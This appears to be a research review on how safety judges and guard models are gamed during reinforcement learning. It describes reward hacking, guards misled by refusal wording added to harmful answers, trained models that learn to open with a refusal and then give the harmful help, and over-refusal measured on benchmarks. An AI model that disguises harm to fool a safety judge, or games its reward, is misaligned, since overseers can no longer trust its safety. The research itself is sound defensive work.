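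The method was tested on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, which had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The checker checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that ended correctly but began wrongly, so copying it earned the reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When every accepted response was audited, 97.2% were correct, and when about a quarter of them were audited, 95.2% were.

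The researchers had made the shortcut easy to find by first fine-tuning the model on examples, 30% of which copied the hint. The audits were also always right. Safety audits would be less reliable, given how little the two human annotators in Lee and colleagues' study agreed.

Egashira and colleagues tried the cruder remedy of using the perfect checker on some training steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough to prevent most of the damage from triggers that had made accuracy level off, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work.

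### Fixing the same number of errors with different results

A developer who finds mistakes in a judge may not be able to fix them all, and the number fixed can be a bad measure of progress. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems. The checker accepted two wrong answers on each problem, one shared by all the problems and one unique to that problem. The researchers compared two repairs that removed the same number of wrongly accepted problem-answer pairs.

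Final accuracy was 98.7% after removing the widely accepted answer and 90.9% after removing the scattered ones. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew from 8 points to 38. The checker's reward was at least 0.973 in every condition, so the training reward would not have revealed the difference.

This happens because a model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Training on a prompt where the checker accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more likely, and training on one where the checker rejects it makes it less likely. Most of the training set therefore discourages an error that the checker accepts only on scattered prompts, but none of it discourages an error that the checker accepts widely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the advantage of spreading an error across many problems disappeared.

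Refusal wording resembles the widely accepted answer, because the same few phrases suit any harmful prompt. A cover story about one subject is more like a scattered error. The comparison is loose, because in the multiplication experiment researchers planted one identical answer as the shared error, in a network with about 100,000 parameters. Harmful responses that share refusal wording still differ in everything else.

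Scattered errors can be fairly harmless in larger models too. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks, using either the original tests or a much more thorough set. The original tests always accepted certain wrong programs, which inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two versions of the model differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks. Wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 400 steps, and the model had already been writing the same kinds of wrong program before training. Li and colleagues suggest that such errors may not spread because each is specific to one task, though they have not tested this on a language model.

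Zhang also predicted which tasks the errors would fall on, using a leakiness score for each task based on 16 programs sampled from the untrained model. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the wrongly rewarded programs during training. They identify exposed tasks, but don't predict whether the model will learn to exploit them.

To find out whether a judge mistakes refusal wording for safety, it may be more useful to check how it ranks particular pairs of responses. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain an access-control program's decisions. One judge gave credit if the factors cited in an explanation were sufficient to determine the decision, and did not penalise extra factors. The model trained with this judge learned to pad its explanations. Its reward ended at 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

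Before training, the researchers tested this judge on pairs of explanations and found that it preferred the worse one 20.8% of the time. It also tended to score explanations too high. These two measurements, along with a short pilot run, predicted which kind of failure would occur, although the amount of damage varied widely between replications. An equivalent test for a safety judge would compare real refusals with harmful responses that contain refusal wording.

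### Adding a refusal to a harmful response

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, come close to running that test. They first looked at the data used to train guard models. WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset, has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, including 10,651 refusals, all labelled "unharmful". In a second dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". This is probably because developers often collect safe responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful responses from models without that training.

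These labels may all be correct. But a classifier trained on them can do well on refusals by recognising their wording, and the data contain few or no examples where this would give the wrong label. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) had already noted that apologies correlate strongly with safety for this reason, and treated them as one of the surface features that might sway a language model judging safety.

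Feng and colleagues then added a refusal to the start of 282 harmful responses from a test set. They tried three wordings of the refusal and counted a failure if any of them changed a guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that were not refusals.

| Guard model | Training data | Verdicts flipped by a refusal | Verdicts flipped by a control sentence |
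|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Not disclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Not disclosed | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Not disclosed | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Not disclosed | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
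| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The percentages are shares of all 282 responses, including those the guard had already missed. WildGuard caught 67.4% of the unaltered responses, so adding a refusal made it miss more than half of the ones it had caught. An apology alone flipped only 7.1% of WildGuard's verdicts, while a single full refusal with an apology flipped 37.7%.

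The two guards at the bottom of the table reacted barely more to refusals than to control sentences. Their training data, Aegis2, includes 5,200 extra safe responses that explain the potential harm, offer other help or change the subject, as well as direct refusals. This suggests that more varied examples of safety weaken the shortcut. But the guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods, and Feng and colleagues did not train the same guard on both kinds of data.

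The shortcut occurs wherever the refusal appears in the response, unlike the early-token effect in language models. On a second test set, WildGuard's failure rate was 54.8% with the refusal at the start, 56.4% in the middle and 59.4% at the end. Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family, which matters because a small judge needs less compute to run throughout training.

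Feng and colleagues removed much of this weakness without retraining the guards. They switched off selected attention heads and neurons in seven guards, which reduced the average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4% with little change in accuracy on ordinary responses. The guards also remained good at recognising real refusals, so a guard does not need the shortcut to do this.

General language models vary just as widely when they act as judges. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 300 harmful responses and 300 refusals. Placing a short refusal and a hypothetical framing before the harmful text flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 8.3% of those by the guard model Llama Guard 4. The figures were 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.3% for the guard model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

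GPT-4o-mini was either a poor judge or a fairly good one on this test, depending on its instructions. The first version already said that a refusal followed by operational detail was unsafe. The flip rate dropped to 1.7% under a stricter version, which told the model to ignore tone and framing and grade only usable harmful content.

Most of the flips were systematic, so rerunning these judges would not remove much of the error. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score each altered response three times and took the majority verdict, the flip rate fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Llama Guard 4 was even more consistent, with 7.9% of responses flipping on all three attempts.

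### From a judge's mistake to a model's habit

These experiments test judges. The researchers added the refusals themselves, so the results do not show that a model in training would learn to do the same.

WildGuard's average error rates would not make disguised harm the dominant response in the three-response example. They imply that it accepts about 33% of open harm and up to about 70% of harm disguised with an added refusal. If it also accepts 98% of real refusals, disguised harm's share of responses grows until the average reward passes about 0.70, peaks at around 11%, and then shrinks as real refusals replace it.

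However, an average of 70%, like any overall error rate, may combine disguised responses that the guard always accepts with others that it always rejects. Training would suppress the rejected ones and keep the accepted ones, which earn as much reward as a real refusal. The version of the example with equal acceptance rates may therefore be the better guide, if the model writes any disguised responses that the guard always accepts.

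A model trained against an automated judge may rarely learn to fool it by adding refusal wording to harmful answers. Even the base models that Qi and colleagues tested hardly ever gave harmful help after a full refusal, and GRPO cannot reinforce responses that the model never writes. The risk is greater if the model already mixes warnings or apologies with harmful content, because the judge could then reward such responses from the start. Researchers could test this directly by training a model against a guard such as WildGuard, then checking the responses the guard accepted with a different judge.

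## Does reducing the judge's score to one bit do the damage?

An automated judge usually produces a probability that a response is harmful, and a developer who wants a binary reward rounds it. A response with a 45% chance of being harmful then gets the same reward as one with a 1% chance. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of this rounding by training the same model with the same judge, using the probability as the reward in some runs and the rounded verdict in others.

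### One judge, two forms of reward

The judge was Jev, a commercial model that answers fixed yes/no questions with a probability instead of text. For harmful prompts, the probability reward was 1 − p, where p is Jev's probability that the response is harmful. The binary reward was 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. On borderline and general prompts, both versions of the reward used the same graded penalty for refusing, so the experiment reduced only the reward for harmful prompts to one bit.

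The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, updating a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. Each run used 9,600 prompts from a pool of 12,000, without repeats. They ran every version twice with different random seeds, but tried the binary reward only on Llama.

In a comparison with human labels before training, Jev passed 30 of 267 harmful responses as safe with at least 93% confidence. It never called a harmless response harmful with that much confidence. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the same 30 responses. If the two models' errors were independent, it would have missed about three.

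During training, two other judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, checked the responses without affecting the reward. The researchers used them to calculate two measures of missed harm. The share is the fraction of harmful responses that Jev confidently passes. The amount is those same responses as a fraction of all responses to harmful prompts, so it equals the rate of harmful responses multiplied by the share. The share can rise while the model becomes safer, because training removes the harm Jev catches faster than the harm it misses.

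The table gives the results for the main Llama runs. Qwen3Guard classified the responses as harmful or not. Each cell compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299.

| Reward and run | Harmful responses | Share that Jev missed | Amount of missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
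| Binary, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Binary, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

The share rose in all four runs, but the amount rose only in the two with the binary reward, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points, both statistically significant. The amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability, significantly in seven. Those 11 runs included both models, several training settings and some runs with an added reward for helpfulness. When gpt-oss decided what was harmful, the amount fell in 10 of the 11 and again rose in both binary runs.

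An ordinary safety benchmark would not have revealed the problem. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Llama gave harmful answers to 28.7% before training and to 16.3% and 16.7% after the two binary runs, an apparent improvement. The probability runs ended at 4.0% and 15.3%, so at the final step the binary reward was clearly worse in only one of the two pairs. But the final step is not very representative. Averaged over the three saved versions of each model, the rates were 8% and 7% with the probability reward and 23% and 14% with the binary one.

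### Groups in which every response ties

Under the binary reward, 92% of harmful-prompt groups contributed nothing to learning because all eight responses in the group received the same reward. In the two main probability runs, the figures were 70% and 75%. Each run contained about 3,840 harmful-prompt groups, so only about 310 contributed to learning under the binary reward, compared with roughly 960 to 1,150 under the probability reward.

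Rare failures are enough to produce a figure like 92%. If each response has a 1% chance of rejection, all eight responses in a group pass with probability 0.99⁸ = 0.92. With 16 responses per group, 85% of groups would still be uniform. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more extreme case, where the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and about 98.7% of groups are uniform even with 128 responses each.

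Llama failed much more than 1% of the time, though. Qwen3Guard classified between 12% and 20% of the responses in the binary runs as harmful. Suppose Jev rejected only half of these, or about 8% of all responses. If every prompt had been equally likely to produce a rejected response, about half of the groups would have been uniform, not 92%. The rejections were probably concentrated on certain prompts, with Llama answering most harmful prompts safely every time and a few harmfully every time. When all eight responses are harmful, a binary reward gives the model no direction in which to improve. With a probability reward, a response that the judge rates 90% likely to be harmful can still score higher than one rated 99%.

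Uniform groups are a general problem with binary rewards. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) found that 69% of groups gave no gradient when a model wrote four answers to each school mathematics problem. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), GRPO safety training failed completely with 30 prompts but worked with 1,000. The suspected cause is that most groups became uniform after the model had seen each prompt about 80 times, but the paper does not report how many did. Repetition cannot explain the 92% in the Llama runs, where each prompt appeared at most once.

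A developer can recover some of the training signal without a more detailed label. *Gradient Starvation* gives each correct answer +1 and each wrong one −1 instead of comparing its score with the group average, so the model can also learn from groups in which every answer gets the same score. Another remedy is to discard those groups and sample new prompts. Neither would correct for harm that a safety judge misses, and the first would give +1 to every harmful response the judge accepts.

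### Whether normalisation cancels the difference in size

Lee and colleagues also describe the binary signal as too large. Early in training, among groups whose rewards varied, the standard deviation averaged about 0.41 under the binary reward and only 0.06 under the probability reward.

GRPO removes this difference in raw size because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. *ViRA* (2026) proves that multiplying all the rewards in a group by a positive constant leaves the advantages unchanged. It also shows that if one response in a group of N scores below the others and the others are tied, its advantage is −√(N − 1), however small the gap. In a group of eight, that response gets −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives −2.47, as in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026).) The runs used this group scaling,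 the documented default in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, which trained the models. The difference in raw size therefore cannot explain why the binary reward did worse.

Normalisation also magnifies small differences in the judge's probabilities, which may be how the probability reward reduced missed harm. Suppose Jev assigns a 1% probability of harm to ordinary refusals and 5% to a harmful response that it misses. The table shows the advantages in two groups of eight.

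| Group | Response | Advantage, binary reward | Advantage, probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open harm still present | Six refusals (p = 0.01) | +0.38 | +0.40 |
| | One missed harm (p = 0.05) | +0.38 | +0.27 |
| | One open harm (p = 0.95) | −2.65 | −2.64 |
| Open harm gone | Seven refusals (p = 0.01) | 0 | +0.38 |
| | One missed harm (p = 0.05) | 0 | −2.65 |

While open harm remains, both rewards reinforce missed harm along with refusals. Once open harm is gone, the binary reward has no effect, but the probability reward penalises missed harm as heavily as it once penalised open harm. This account explains both the slow learning under the binary reward and the growth in missed harm, provided that the judge rates the harm it misses as even slightly more dangerous than a real refusal. Uniform groups alone would explain only the slow learning.

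The same magnification is a drawback when small differences are mostly noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division by the standard deviation improved results with dense, noisy rewards and made little difference with sparse, noise-free ones. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in a normalised update, and this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. If the noise in the rewards stayed the same, reducing their standard deviation from 0.41 to 0.06 would multiply the bound by about 47.

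Studies of other tasks disagree on whether a more detailed reward is worth this noise. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) scores an answer 1 only if retrieved documents support everything in it, and argues that this gives a cleaner signal than a continuous score. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, trained a model for empathetic conversation and found that discrete rewards worked better than continuous ones and delayed reward hacking. By contrast, *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) gave half credit for repairs that ran but did not fix the fault. During training with a binary reward, which scored these repairs as complete failures, the share of all repairs that compiled fell from 87.8% to 84.3%.

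Researchers could test the explanation in the table by scaling rewards across the whole batch instead of within each group. *Many Right Answers* shows that a group's weight in the update then depends on its share of the reward variance. A group with a standard deviation of 0.06 would carry about 2% of the weight of one at 0.41. If missed harm no longer fell under the probability reward, the earlier fall probably happened because scaling within groups magnified small differences.

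### Training against WildGuard

A probability reward offers no protection if the judge rates disguised harm as highly as a real refusal. In tests by Feng and colleagues, added refusals misled WildGuard more easily than any other guard tested. Lee and colleagues also trained Llama on WildGuard's probabilities.

According to Qwen3Guard, harmful responses fell from 8.8% to 0.4% in one run and from 10.1% to 0.6% in the other, and the amount of missed harm hardly changed. According to gpt-oss, missed harm rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of responses in the first run, a significant increase, and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the second, which was not significant. Most of the responses behind the rise opened with a refusal and then provided what the user had asked for. If gpt-oss's judgments of these responses are correct, a model in training can apparently learn to produce the kind of harmful response that WildGuard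 fails to flag.

Qwen3Guard classified only 18 of 310 such responses as unsafe. The opening refusals could have misled it too, but the larger Qwen3Guard model was fairly robust to added refusals in Feng and colleagues' tests. The responses may instead have contained only mildly harmful material, especially as the researchers counted Qwen3Guard's "Controversial" label as safe. The benchmark results also conflict. Harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 28.7% to 4.0% and 6.3%, while the average harm score on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests with its own grader, rose from 0.018 to 0.046 and 0.031. No human annotator checked the responses from these runs.

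### How much the comparison can support

The rise in missed harm under the binary reward was statistically significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, where it was 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points in the two runs. On all other prompts, missed harm rose by 1.1 and 1.2 points, which could be chance. Health prompts account for little more than a third of the total increase because they made up only about a tenth of the harmful prompts. The researchers split the prompts this way after seeing the results, and gpt-oss's judgements showed no significant change on health prompts in either run.

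It is also uncertain how much of the missed harm was real. The two human annotators labelled responses from late in two of the probability runs. Of 18 responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe, only two had a final human label of "harmful". If Qwen3Guard overstated harm to the same extent in the binary runs, the true rise would be about 0.2 points, not 1.5 or 1.7. But the annotators did not review the binary runs, and their agreement with each other was only 0.21.

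The same uncertainty affects a finding about stronger judges. In the human sample, Jev confidently passed ten responses whose final label was "harmful". GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each flagged only one of the ten, the same one. Even very capable judges may miss the same kinds of harm as Jev, but the two annotators never agreed that any of the ten was harmful, so the judges may have been right to pass some of them.

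Two seeds are few for runs that vary this much. Midway through the binary runs, the share of safe responses to harmful prompts dropped to about 71%. It fell to 43% in a run where GPT-4o-mini gave a binary verdict on every response to a harmful prompt. In the other Llama run with GPT-4o-mini, it never fell below 78%, so chance plays a large part.

The GPT-4o-mini runs are also the only evidence about binary verdicts on Qwen. Missed harm rose in both Llama runs and fell in both Qwen runs, but none of the changes was significant. In the Qwen runs, 85% and 86% of groups were uniform, compared with 40% when Qwen trained on Jev's probability. Having few varied groups therefore does not always increase missed harm. The effect of reducing the score to one bit may depend on the model, or on how often the judge makes mistakes on the kinds of responses the model tends to write.

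### A rough estimate of discrimination

Missed harm shows how a model exploits a judge, but not whether the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues do not report the discrimination index d′, which would measure this, but their benchmark figures allow a rough calculation. The table below counts every HarmBench request that did not get a harmful answer as a correct refusal. False refusals come from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful, except in the last column, which uses the 250 safe prompts from XSTest. Cells with two figures show one for each seed.

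| Model and reward | HarmBench, no harmful answer | OR-Bench-Hard, refused | d′ with OR-Bench-Hard | d′ with XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 71.3% | 28.7% | 1.12 | 1.97 |
| Llama, Jev's probability | 96.0% / 84.7% | 25.6% / 15.7% | 2.41 / 2.03 | 3.31 / 2.48 |
| Llama, Jev's binary verdict | 83.7% / 83.3% | 9.0% / 24.0% | 2.32 / 1.67 | 2.65 / 2.88 |
| Llama, GPT-4o-mini's binary verdict | 94.0% / 92.3% | 29.7% / 31.5% | 2.09 / 1.91 | 3.02 / 2.92 |
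| Qwen, before training | 76.0% | 17.9% | 1.63 | 2.08 |
| Qwen, Jev's probability | 94.7% / 95.3% | 47.8% / 76.9% | 1.67 / 0.94 | 2.90 / 2.49 |
| Qwen, GPT-4o-mini's binary verdict | 83.0% / 80.3% | 19.2% / 15.5% | 1.82 / 1.87 | 2.48 / 2.48 |

Llama's d′ rose in every run, including those with binary verdicts. It gave fewer harmful answers and, in both runs with Jev's binary verdict, also refused fewer harmless requests, which a general increase in refusals could not explain. With OR-Bench-Hard, average d′ is 2.22 for Jev's probability and 2.00 for its binary verdict, but under either reward the two seeds differ by more than this gap. With XSTest, the binary reward gives the higher d′ for one of the seeds. These figures give little reason to think that rounding the score made Llama worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, even though it increased missed harm.

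Qwen's results with Jev's probability were quite different. The harmful answers nearly disappeared, but refusals of OR-Bench-Hard prompts rose from 17.9% to 47.8% and 76.9% in the two runs. Its d′ was unchanged in one run and fell by about 0.7 in the other, while the criterion moved from 0.11 to −0.78 and −1.21. By this measure, Qwen became safer mostly by refusing more. Training on GPT-4o-mini's binary verdicts removed fewer of the harmful answers, but it left Qwen's refusals of harmless requests almost unchanged and raised d′ slightly.

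With XSTest, however, Qwen's d′ rose under both rewards. *OR-Bench* (2024) built its hard set from safe prompts that at least three leading models had rejected, so it consists of prompts that models tend to refuse wrongly. Qwen may have become better at separating harmful requests from fairly easy harmless ones, and worse at separating them from difficult ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth obtained a d′ of 1.79 for Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench and XSTest, close to the 1.97 here and well above the 1.12 with OR-Bench-Hard.

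The calculation is approximate for other reasons too. HarmBench's classifier checks for harmful content, so it counts a vague or incompetent answer as safe even if the model did not refuse. A different judge, Qwen3Guard, identified the refusals of harmless requests. The harmful and harmless prompts come from separate collections and are not matched pairs, so a model could tell some apart by subject or style.

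The safety reward also may not be the only cause of Llama's improvement, because every version, including the binary one, kept the graded penalty for refusing borderline and general prompts.

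## Do trained models separate harmful from harmless requests that look alike?

In Lee and colleagues' runs, Qwen seemed to get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones when the harmless prompts came from XSTest, but not when they came from OR-Bench-Hard. The two benchmarks choose their prompts differently, which affects what a refusal on each means.

### How the benchmarks match their prompts

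XSTest matches prompts by wording. Its 250 hand-written safe prompts contain words or phrases that usually signal danger, and a second set uses similar wording to ask for something harmful. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) illustrates this kind of contrast with "Where can I shoot a good photo?" and "How do I shoot someone?" A model that reacted only to the word "shoot" would treat both alike. JailbreakBench matches prompts by subject, with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes.

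OR-Bench has no such pairs but is much larger, with 80,000 automatically generated prompts that sound harmful but are not. High refusal rates on its hard subset are partly due to the subset being drawn from prompts that leading models had refused. A separate set of 655 toxic prompts identifies models that answer everything.

Researchers score responses to the harmless prompts by counting refusals, either by searching for stock phrases or by asking a language model whether the response declined. A safety judge is unsuitable because refusing a harmless prompt is still a safe response. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that Llama Guard 3 would label a refusal of a harmless XSTest prompt "safe".

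### Results for recent models

The best commercial models score near the maximum on older over-refusal benchmarks. In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and found the classic over-refusal sets "close to saturated" (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). Jordan also separately recorded the requests that a provider's classifier blocked. A refusal rate that includes those blocks describes the whole product, not only what the model learned.

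Models still have trouble with specialised requests. In *RefusalBench* (2026), three of the models tested refused more than half of the biology prompts written as legitimate research requests.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often smaller open models refused JailbreakBench's matched prompts. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those refusal rates, with the usual correction for small samples.

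| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92% | 10% | 2.6 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 92% | 11% | 2.6 | −0.1 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 2.6 | −0.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 38% | 1% | 1.9 | 1.2 |

All four models clearly separate the two kinds of request. Zhang, Xu and colleagues measure this separation with a "harm gap", the difference between the first two columns, which is 82 points for Llama and 37 for Mistral. Much of the difference between these two models reflects Mistral's low refusal rate overall, and they are closer when compared by d′. The researchers also followed one published training recipe through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and the harm gap rose from 55 to 80 points. That overall rise does not show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

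Models' ability to separate the two appears weaker on harder prompts. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) report in *Which Words a Model Fears* that Qwen3.5-4B refused 98.6% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts but also 88.6% of the hard harmless ones, giving a d′ of only about 1.0.

### Harmless wording in harmful training examples

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces false refusals to the harmless parts of harmful training examples. For example, a request that begins "Explain the steps" and asks how to break into an office filing cabinet and steal documents has a harmful aim, but its opening words and its mentions of an office and a filing cabinet are harmless. A model trained to refuse the whole request may come to associate these harmless parts with refusal as well.

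To isolate these "refusal triggers", the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful request, changing only enough to make it harmless. The example became a request to access the cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". If GPT-4o would not answer the rewritten request, they tried again.

They then fine-tuned an "uncensored" Llama 3 model, which rarely refused anything, on examples of refusals. Its refusal rate on the triggers rose from 3.6% to 100%. When helpful answers to general prompts carried 80% of the weight in training, the rate was still 71%. It fell to 45% for looser rewrites that dropped several details of the original request, so the model refused less often as requests became less similar to the training examples.

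Xue and colleagues also measured how close harmless test queries were to the triggers inside a Llama 2 model that they had fine-tuned only on refusals. They took the model's activations at each query's last token, from the 15th layer onwards, and calculated the cosine similarity to the nearest 5, 10, 15 or 20 triggers. Queries that the model refused were closer to the triggers than queries it answered. This fits their explanation but does not establish it. The fine-tuned model also refused 95% of the triggers, and its activations at the last token may already reflect the coming refusal. That alone could make refused queries look like triggers. Measuring the distances before fine-tuning would avoid this problem.

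Changing the training data is a better test. The researchers replaced about 22,000 general helpful examples from the Alpaca dataset with 248 helpful answers to trigger prompts, both for supervised training and for reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. The table shows the results for the uncensored Llama 3 model. Each d′ value is calculated by comparing the harmful JailbreakBench prompts with one of the harmless sets.

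| Training | Harmful refused | Harmless refused, JailbreakBench | Harmless refused, OR-Bench-Hard | d′ with each harmless set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 17% | 0.4 / 0.1 |
| Supervised, general data | 100% | 96% | 99.8% | 0.9 / −0.3 |
| Supervised, trigger data | 97% | 56% | 59% | 1.7 / 1.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, general data | 100% | 67% | 98% | 2.1 / 0.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, trigger data | 95% | 18% | 57% | 2.5 / 1.4 |

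With general data, reinforcement learning made the model refuse far more harmless requests, yet its d′ on matched subjects rose from 0.4 to 2.1. The model had learned to separate requests by more than subject, but it could hardly separate harmful requests from OR-Bench-Hard prompts. Trigger data improved d′ most on those prompts under both kinds of training. On matched subjects, reinforcement learning gave a higher d′ than supervised training with the same data. Small differences in the table are unreliable because the harmful set has only 100 prompts and a refusal rate of 100% makes d′ depend heavily on the correction.

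After reinforcement learning, the model trained with trigger data also answered 25% of the harmful requests in another test set, Sorry-Bench, compared with 8% for the model trained with general data. Part of the drop in false refusals therefore came from the model refusing less often overall.

### The effect of a single word

Xue and colleagues rewrote whole requests, while Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita changed one word at a time and tested eight open models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They first added an unrelated word associated with harm to the end of harmful prompts that the models had often answered. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

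An added word can change what a request appears to be about, though. When the researchers added sexual terms, slurs and similar words to plainly harmless prompts, Qwen3.5-4B refused more often, and in 98.6% of its refusals it treated the added word as part of the request. Such a refusal may be a reasonable response to a strange prompt.

Replacing a word with a synonym is a cleaner test. On OR-Bench-Hard prompts that a model had refused, replacing the most alarming word lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, while replacing a neutral word changed it by at most 2. But many of the replacements also changed the meaning of the prompt. GPT-6 Luna judged that 61% of the edited prompts still asked for the same thing, and Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that 79% did. Among edits that both accepted, the reduction was 2 to 16 points. Single words therefore affect refusals, but models still refused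 most of these prompts after the most alarming word was replaced.

The models also took account of context. The researchers found a direction in the activations along which harm-related words pushed a model towards refusal. In XSTest, "kill" was the most influential word in both the safe and the unsafe prompts. Even so, a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scored higher along this direction than a randomly chosen safe one between 94% and 99.8% of the time, depending on the model, which keyword matching alone could not achieve.

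### Training without the refusal sentence

The word experiments used finished models, so they cannot show whether safety training caused the sensitivity. Kim and Kim tested this in supervised training by fine-tuning base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 refusals of harmful requests. In one version, each refusal began with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gave the reason. In another, each refusal gave only the reason.

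The table gives their results for two models on two sets of openly harmful requests (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct) and on the safe prompts from XSTest. The d′ values are again calculations, one for each harmful set.

| Model and training responses | Harmful requests answered | Safe XSTest prompts answered | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, sentence and reason | 2% / 2% | 39% | 1.8 / 1.7 |
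| Llama-3.1-8B, reason only | 2% / 6% | 71% | 2.6 / 2.1 |
| Mistral-7B, sentence and reason | 1% / 0% | 49% | 2.3 / 2.6 |
| Mistral-7B, reason only | 4% / 6% | 75% | 2.4 / 2.2 |

Removing the sentence greatly reduced false refusals in both models. Llama also became better at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests. The evidence for Mistral is mixed, because it also answered slightly more harmful requests, and a change of a few percentage points near zero has a large effect on d′. Its improvement on XSTest may mostly reflect a greater tendency to answer requests of either kind.

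A fixed opening seems to cause some of the refusals of safe prompts, whatever its wording. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before each reason, Llama answered 44% of the safe prompts. With 15 different wordings of the refusal sentence, it answered 55%, still well below the 71% it reached with no opening. The content of the reason also mattered. Llama answered 80% of the safe prompts when the reasons named the requested action and its danger, but 66% when they referred only to "such a request".

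In another experiment, Kim and Kim used training requests containing "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot", and added the refusal sentence only to responses for one of the five words. They then tested each model on 50 harmless requests per word. Adding the sentence for "shoot", for example, reduced the model's answer rate on harmless "shoot" requests from 88% to 72%.

Answers to harmless "money" requests fell from 60% to 36% when the sentence accompanied "money", but most of this drop was not specific to that pairing, since they also fell to 42% when the sentence accompanied any of the other words. It is fairer to compare the model trained with the sentence for a given word to the four models trained with it for other words. By this measure the drop ranges from 6 points for "money" to about 17 for "shoot", and averages 11. The effect is modest but is in the same direction for all five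 words, which is good evidence that supervised training can tie refusal to particular words.

Reinforcement learning doesn't supply a refusal sentence. But GRPO tends to make the most common kind of accepted response even more common, so a model could settle on a stock refusal sentence of its own. Whether it would then become equally sensitive to words is an open question.

### Reinforcement learning in a released model

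Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives figures for safety training in Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection trained a separate safety model with supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. It then trained Beam to imitate both this model and another with stronger general abilities, a process called distillation.

During reinforcement learning, a judge classified how each response handled the request. A response to a harmful request passed if it refused or "pivoted", meaning it gave useful help with a different goal, such as finding crisis support. A response to a harmless request passed only if it answered. This pass/fail reward is coarse because it treats refusals and pivots alike, but it does penalise blanket refusal.

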